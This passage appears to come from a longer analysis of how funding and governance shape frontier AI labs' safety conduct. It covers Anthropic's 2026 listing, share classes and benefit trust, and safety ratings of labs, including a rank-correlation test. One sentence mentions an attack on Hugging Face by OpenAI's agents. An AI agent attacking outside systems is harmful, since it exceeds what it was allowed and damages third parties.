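In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Earlier press reports had put the additional amount at $30 billion. Anthropic can ask for this money if it meets conditions in certain computing contracts and its revenue over the previous 12 months reaches set targets. Zinner found that Google can postpone the related funding if Anthropic misses a revenue target.

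This is the clearest public example of a funding term that could penalize a safety delay. The risk looks small for now, because Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets. Slower growth would increase the risk, and Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third.

Amazon's remaining investment depends on Anthropic's computing capacity, whereas Google's terms depend on sales. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Anthropic could delay a launch for six months and still collect this money if its data centres grew on schedule. A decision to stop building larger models would be a greater risk to this funding, because the company would then need less new capacity.

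### What a six-month delay would cost

Suppose that Anthropic had stopped releasing new models for six months from the end of October 2026. Its annualized revenue was then about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after 30 September. If those payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would have owed $35.4 billion during the six months.

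The table shows three scenarios. In the first, Anthropic does not delay, and its annualized revenue keeps growing by $10 billion a month. In the other two, Anthropic delays, and its sales either stay flat or fall steadily by half as customers move to better models from other companies.

| | Revenue over six months | Committed payments | Payments as a share of revenue | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
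| No delay | $55.5 billion | $35.4 billion | 64% | $20 billion |
| Delay, flat sales | $40.5 billion | $35.4 billion | 87% | $5 billion |
| Delay, sales fall by half | $30.4 billion | $35.4 billion | 116% | −$5 billion |

If sales stay flat, Anthropic loses 27 percent of its expected revenue but about three-quarters of what it would have had left after paying its suppliers, because those payments are fixed. The example probably overstates the effect of the delay a little, since Anthropic could cancel some SpaceXAI capacity in 2027. However, it leaves out any sales that Anthropic would fail to recover after the six months.

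Anthropic could still afford such a delay. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the listing raised about $117 billion more. Either sum would cover a full year of the commitments, but around $830 billion falls due after that first year. If the last payment is in April 2036, when the Amazon contract ends, those later payments average nearly $100 billion a year. A delay in 2027 would slow Anthropic's growth, but the same delay in 2030 could threaten its survival if sales had not risen enough by then.

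### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its shares into five classes, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
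| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 percent, but neither gained a general vote because they hold Class N shares. Their agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent. Amazon's stake appears to exceed its cap. If it is exactly at the cap, the percentage must be calculated on about 16.1 billion shares (Amazon's 1.936 billion ÷ 0.12) rather than the 13.2 billion outstanding, probably because the total includes some shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6 percent. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do not protect Anthropic from an investor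 that wants to own more.

The founders' control comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98 percent of their other shares and keep this vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders. The vote expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

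The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, so the founders can choose those directors by themselves. Before the listing, investors had elected one director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) identifies that director as Yasmin Razavi. The new structure took this seat out of investors' control.

### The trust and who can overrule it

The trust elects the other four directors, although one of these appointments needs additional approval. It has had a majority of the seats since February 2026, but in early October one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Until the trust filled that seat, its directors could not outvote the others, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

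The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to either persuade the directors to stop the release or appoint different directors.

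At the time of the October filing, the trust had four trustees for its five positions: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees themselves. This protects them from investors, but it also means that nobody outside the trust can easily replace them if they do the job badly.

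It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders might have this power, which Fried and Reiter later called a "kill switch". But loops did not find it in the company's charter as it stood in October 2026, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. If he is right, the listing made the trust safer from outside investors but left it exposed to the people who run the company. The founders would still need the employees' support to overrule it. Employees with valuable shares are among the superstakeholders the *Amoral Drift* chapter warned about, but they might also use this power against trustees who cared too little about safety.

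### Objections from both sides

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to judging AI safety. None of the four trustees is best known for technical work on AI. Paul Christiano, who is best known for such work, left the trust in April 2024 for a government job and now serves on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Technical expertise matters more if the trustees are supposed to notice when directors have misjudged a technical risk than if they only have to choose good directors.

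Investors have the opposite worry, that they are funding a company whose mistakes they cannot correct. The prospectus warned that Class A holders generally could not affect any shareholder decision, "regardless of how they vote". The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Fried and Reiter's warning about mission guardians gives investors another reason to worry.

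Past listings offer investors some reassurance. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the better results, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it. Few of the companies with more than one class of shares also had a trust choosing most of their directors.

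*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic defends the trust as a supplement to the ordinary public benefit corporation. If shareholders alone chose the directors, those who put the public's interests ahead of shareholders' might lose their seats. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance both sets of interests. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they can reappoint a director who has cost its shareholders money.

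The founders' Class F share is harder to defend on these grounds, because the founders are rich shareholders. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the financial motive but still leaves each with a fortune. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Both founders who care about safety and founders who simply like being in charge would want that. The founders of many technology companies without a safety mission have similar powers, so the Class F share is weak evidence for the mission account.

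### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its expected range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion, including proceeds from the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy. About $2 billion went to the founders for shares they sold, and the rest went to the company. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 on the second.

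Axios had suggested that some investors might value Anthropic lower because of its legal form. Some may have, but the price still exceeded the expected range. Investors either thought the founders and the trust would rarely sacrifice profit or wanted a share of the growth enough to accept the risk. Their willingness to buy without control also shows how much bargaining power rapid growth had given Anthropic. A weaker company might have had to offer them more votes.

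Seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each. TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, paid $500 million. At least five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Broadcom already leased equipment to Anthropic and had offered to lend it money for the rent.

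The sale also weakened some of the conditions on Anthropic's funding. Google's $10 billion counted towards the $20 billion it had promised, so only the other $10 billion still depends on conditions such as the revenue targets. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and its purchase in the sale counted towards that total. Anthropic thus received $12.5 billion from the two companies without having to meet the conditions first. With about $117 billion in new cash, it could lose Google's remaining $10 billion with little effect for a year or two.

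### Pressure that does not need votes

The founders' majority protects Anthropic's social commitments much better than a promise in a mission statement would, because it blocks the takeovers through which Hart and Zingales expected public companies to lose such commitments. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. Investors can't vote out directors for delaying a model, and suppliers gain no votes by buying more Class N shares.

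However, Anthropic has to make minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whoever chooses its directors, and it needs growing sales to do so. The terms that give these suppliers influence are in contracts rather than the company's charter. Zinner rightly adds that having contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. A supplier may never need to, because Anthropic's managers can work out what a delay would cost.

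The founders' votes also don't remove pressure from customers, governments or competitors. Businesses can move their work to another lab, and the Pentagon dispute showed that a government can threaten a company's sales without owning shares in it. Competitors can continue developing their models even if the founders choose to slow down.

The share price may affect employees more than it did before. Bercea reports that Anthropic's current and former staff could start selling some of their shares on the first day of trading, and that more become available in stages until November 2027. Several stages come after Anthropic publishes financial results, so a costly delay could lower the price just as employees were about to sell. This makes the pause of 30 November somewhat better evidence for the mission account, because Anthropic held back new models about two weeks before a stage that freed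 up to 303 million shares. The share price may not have fallen, though, and investors may have expected the pause to be short.

The new structure should make Anthropic's decisions easier to interpret. While the company was private, it could have weakened a safeguard because investors might otherwise have withheld funding or objected through their board seat. Anthropic now has enough cash to cover at least a year of commitments, and its founders cannot lose a general shareholder vote if they vote together. If they give up a safeguard in 2027, the most likely explanations will be the contracts they signed, competition, or their own judgment.

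## Companies paid for by a parent or a founder

If outside backers weaken safety, the labs that need them least should behave most safely. Google and Meta pay for their models out of advertising profits, DeepSeek is backed by its founder's hedge fund, and Musk controls xAI. Studying these companies can test the dependence explanation in a way that studying OpenAI and Anthropic can't, because those two have had to keep raising money from outsiders.

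A parent company is also a backer, and usually a more powerful one than any investor. It owns the lab, supplies its computing and chooses its chief executive, and the lab can't switch to another backer. By Emerson's reasoning, such a lab depends heavily on one party instead of moderately on several. A rich parent could shield its lab from pressure to rush, but it could also rush the lab without persuading anyone else.

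### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control over their technology before they sold the company. According to 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the 2014 acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence the lab created. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders reportedly belonged to it.

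DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

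DeepMind's founders wanted control over AGI to rest with people who did not answer to Google, but Google, their funder, refused. It had an ordinary commercial reason, since few companies would pay for a lab they could not direct, and nobody has shown that the refusal led DeepMind to release anything dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine companies, found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

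A parent can also replace the head of its lab. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed and that the lab had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Choosing the chief executive is the kind of control that Pfeffer and Salancik considered most important. But Hassabis may have wanted the change, because it lets him concentrate on science.

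Google had already dropped an ethical limit while Hassabis was in charge. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

Google didn't need defence contracts to pay for its models, so a shortage of capital cannot explain why it relaxed its ban on military use. It might have wanted more government business for its cloud division, or Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might sincerely have changed his mind about rival states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also relaxed their bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. These companies have very different backers, so they probably had some other reason in common, such as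 growing demand from the American government. Some DeepMind staff objected to its military contracts but didn't stop them.

### A safety report that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document explaining how the developer built and tested the model. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to be open about its safety tests and any government involvement in them. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out the omission on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

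That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Hassabis, published by PauseAI (2025), which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. They called the release a breach of trust and complained that the short card contained almost nothing of substance about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

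Google had called the March version a "preview", so part of the dispute is about when a model counts as deployed. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. That is the more sensible rule, because a dangerous model can do as much harm in a public preview as after an official launch.

Google could have delayed its release by three weeks as easily as almost any company, but it went ahead. Others behaved similarly that spring. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google and Meta were funded mainly by advertising, and OpenAI by investors. Competition explains the similarity better than the need for outside capital does. If that need were the main cause of such shortcuts, Google and Meta should have taken more care than OpenAI. However,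 a late or thin report does not prove that a company's testing was poor.

Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

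### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes and could hold back a model for a year. But Meta still depends on people spending time with its products, because it sells their attention to advertisers. OpenAI faced similar pressure when it let users' approval shape ChatGPT. The panel that graded Meta for the Future of Life Institute criticized it for incidents involving sexualized companion chatbots and for a record on children's safety that led to a $375 million jury finding. Meta also enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it, which makes it harder for staff to act as a check on the founder.

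Yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking between December 2025 and July 2026. It published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. Advertising paid for its models throughout, so its source of money can't explain the improvement. The new leaders might explain it, as Hambrick and Mason's theory would suggest. The law might also have contributed, because several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

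Musk's xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Its troubles began earlier, with Grok 4 in July 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released the model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, contained no such thresholds. xAI removed them after the model's release, whereas Anthropic narrowed its security standard before a launch.

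Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make large numbers of sexualized images of real people, including children. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited this when they gave xAI a failing grade for current harms. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

xAI's record is a problem for both accounts. Musk has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic and personally supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian safety law. He also had the power to make his company careful. If founders' stated fears predicted conduct, xAI should have been among the safest labs. The mission account can reply that xAI's official purpose, understanding the universe, doesn't mention safety, but this makes the account depend heavily on which of a founder's statements one chooses.

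xAI isn't a pure example of a company free from outsiders either. It raised money from investors before it merged with SpaceX, which has since sold shares to the public. Still, none of those investors could overrule Musk. A lab that relied on banks and hospitals as customers would have had a stronger commercial reason to prevent the image scandal, so less dependence on others may sometimes mean less caution.

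### DeepSeek and Chinese regulation

DeepSeek's parent is a hedge fund, so the lab has faced unusually little pressure to earn money. It has not published a safety framework, signed the Seoul commitments or answered the institute's survey. The panel gave it an F overall.

Some of this reflects Chinese regulation, which requires security assessments before launch, the filing of algorithms with the government, and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute warns that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary promises because regulators already tell them what to do, so DeepSeek's silence doesn't prove that it is careless. However, none of China's binding national rules explicitly deals with frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, so a company could comply with them and still neglect those risks.

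Comparing DeepSeek with a Chinese lab that has outside investors would help show whether DeepSeek's funding makes a difference. Moonshot is the obvious candidate, but the institute does not grade it.

### Two scales for rating the labs

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so a common scale would help. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of seven experts grade AI companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. It also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine returned. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew well and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them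 across reviewers and then across areas.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues of the nonprofit SaferAI took a narrower approach, scoring the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice found at any company for each criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores are not just due to criteria that no company meets.

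| Company | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade and score, July 2026 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | No framework |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | No framework |
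| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that have relied most on outside investors, lead both lists. Their lead over the other frontier labs is especially large on governance, where Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 49 percent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. On analysing risks, all five scored between 21 and 28 percent. A plausible reason for the governance gap is that a lab with outside investors has to put in writing who decides what, while a parent or controlling founder can leave this vague.

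Both methods have serious weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks without checking whether the companies followed them, so a company could score well on promises it doesn't keep, or badly because it left its actual practices out. They checked whether a company had set a threshold but not whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause that Anthropic later dropped. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, which makes any favouritism easier to detect.

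The Future of Life Institute assesses much more than promises, but it can't verify what companies tell it. It also campaigns on AI risk, although the outside panel awards the grades. Its evidence predates the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI's C does not reflect that failure. The two ratings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the part of its index on frameworks.

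Framework scores and the index can still rank companies differently. Meta's framework scored slightly above Google DeepMind's, but Meta scored well below Google DeepMind on the index. Meta had hedged less than Google and made more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. The index also gives credit for safety research, and Google DeepMind publishes a good deal of it.

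### Ranking seven labs

A rank correlation can test whether labs that rely more on outside capital have lower safety scores. The calculation below uses the seven labs that have an index grade and whose funding is discussed above, which leaves out Moonshot.

Under the ordering rule, labs that raise money from outside investors to build their models come before labs whose parent company pays. In the first group, OpenAI comes before Anthropic because Anthropic has more revenue of its own, and xAI comes third because Musk's other companies can support it. In the second group, labs with less profitable parents come first because those parents are treated as more reliant on outsiders, and DeepSeek comes last because its parent is not listed on a stock market.

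| Lab | Main source of money | Reliance on outside capital (1 = most) | Safety rank (1 = best) | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Outside investors and sales | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | Outside investors and Musk's companies | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent's commerce and cloud businesses | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | Its own advertising | 5 | 4 | 1 |
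| Google DeepMind | Parent's advertising | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | Parent hedge fund | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are identical. If d is the difference between a lab's two ranks and n is the number of labs, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 22) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.61

The coefficient is positive, at 0.61, so labs that relied more on outside capital tended to score better. If outside capital were the main threat to safety, the coefficient should be close to −1. But with only seven labs, the result is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which would require a coefficient of about 0.79 in either direction. Ranks assigned at random would give a coefficient at least this far from zero roughly one time in six.

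The result also depends on debatable choices. xAI could be counted as a founder's company, because Musk is rich enough to support it and no investor can overrule him. It would then drop to sixth in reliance, just ahead of DeepSeek, and Alibaba, Meta and Google DeepMind would each move up one place. The squared differences would add up to 10, and the coefficient would rise to 0.82, which is statistically significant. Somebody who preferred this ordering could report that labs more reliant on outside investors tend to be safer.

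That finding would not hold for the previous index, from December. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI ranked above Meta in that index, and DeepSeek above Alibaba. With that index's ranks and the same revised ordering, the coefficient is only 0.50.

Leaving out Mistral and Z.ai matters even more. Both are much smaller than OpenAI and raise money from outside investors. Placing them at the top of the original ordering, because their sales are modest and they have no rich parent, makes the squared rank differences among the nine companies add up to 122 and gives a coefficient of −0.02. Placing them just after xAI gives about 0.4. With nine companies, the coefficient would need to be about 0.70 to be statistically significant. No version comes close to the strong negative result that a simple theory of harmful investors predicts, but there are too few data to rule out a moderate harmful effect.

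### Ratings that reward publication

Publishing documents and answering questions both raise a company's score. One of the index's six areas is information sharing, and one indicator in that area is whether the company returned the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2026, xAI failed for the first time to return it. Its information-sharing grade fell from a C in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a D. The institute can't easily tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just disclosing little of what it does.

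This could produce the positive correlation even if funding had no effect on safety itself. A lab that has to reassure investors and business customers has a reason to publish its tests and policies. Google can decide to fund Gemini in an internal meeting, and the hedge fund owner who pays for DeepSeek's models doesn't need a public document to decide whether to fund the next one.

The index's grades for current harms rely less on what companies say about themselves, because they include models' results on outside safety benchmarks. Anthropic still led with a B−, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. But Alibaba and Z.ai, which have published no frameworks, got a C−, while Meta, which has published one, got a D−. The top of the ranking therefore seems fairly robust, and the order below it depends more on which documents companies publish. The current-harms grades still leave out harms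 that are hard to measure and give little information about catastrophic risks.

### When safety attracts the money

Safety could also attract funding. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it win business customers, their spending made the company grow, and that growth attracted investors. A comparison of labs at one moment would then show a correlation between outside capital and safety, even if investors later made the labs they funded less safe.

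Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab would score 3.2 on the index if nobody pressured it, and a careless lab would score 1.0. Investors notice the careful lab's success, buy shares and press it to move faster, which reduces its score to 2.7. Because it still ranks far above the careless lab, its investors would look harmless or even helpful, although their pressure lowered its score by half a point.

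Comparing each lab with its earlier self avoids part of this problem. Between the last two editions of the index, Anthropic raised about $95 billion in two funding rounds and kept its C+. OpenAI also raised a great deal and fell to a C. Meta improved without any change in how it paid for its models. These results suggest no consistent effect of funding, but six months is a short period, and the institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use during that time. That change alone could have shifted the grades.

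A lab's founding purpose could also explain both its funding and its score. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI pursued their missions outside any large company, so they later needed investors, while DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google. These three labs hold the top three places in the index despite their very different funding. If ranks were random, three labs named in advance would have a 1 in 35 chance of taking the top three of seven places.

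Nobody named them in advance, so that figure exaggerates how surprising the pattern is. The index also measures many of the things that founders worried about AI would choose to work on, such as research into keeping advanced systems under control. A safety-minded founding may help explain why some labs do better than others, but it has not been enough to make any of them do well on the index's absolute scale, where the highest grade was a C+.
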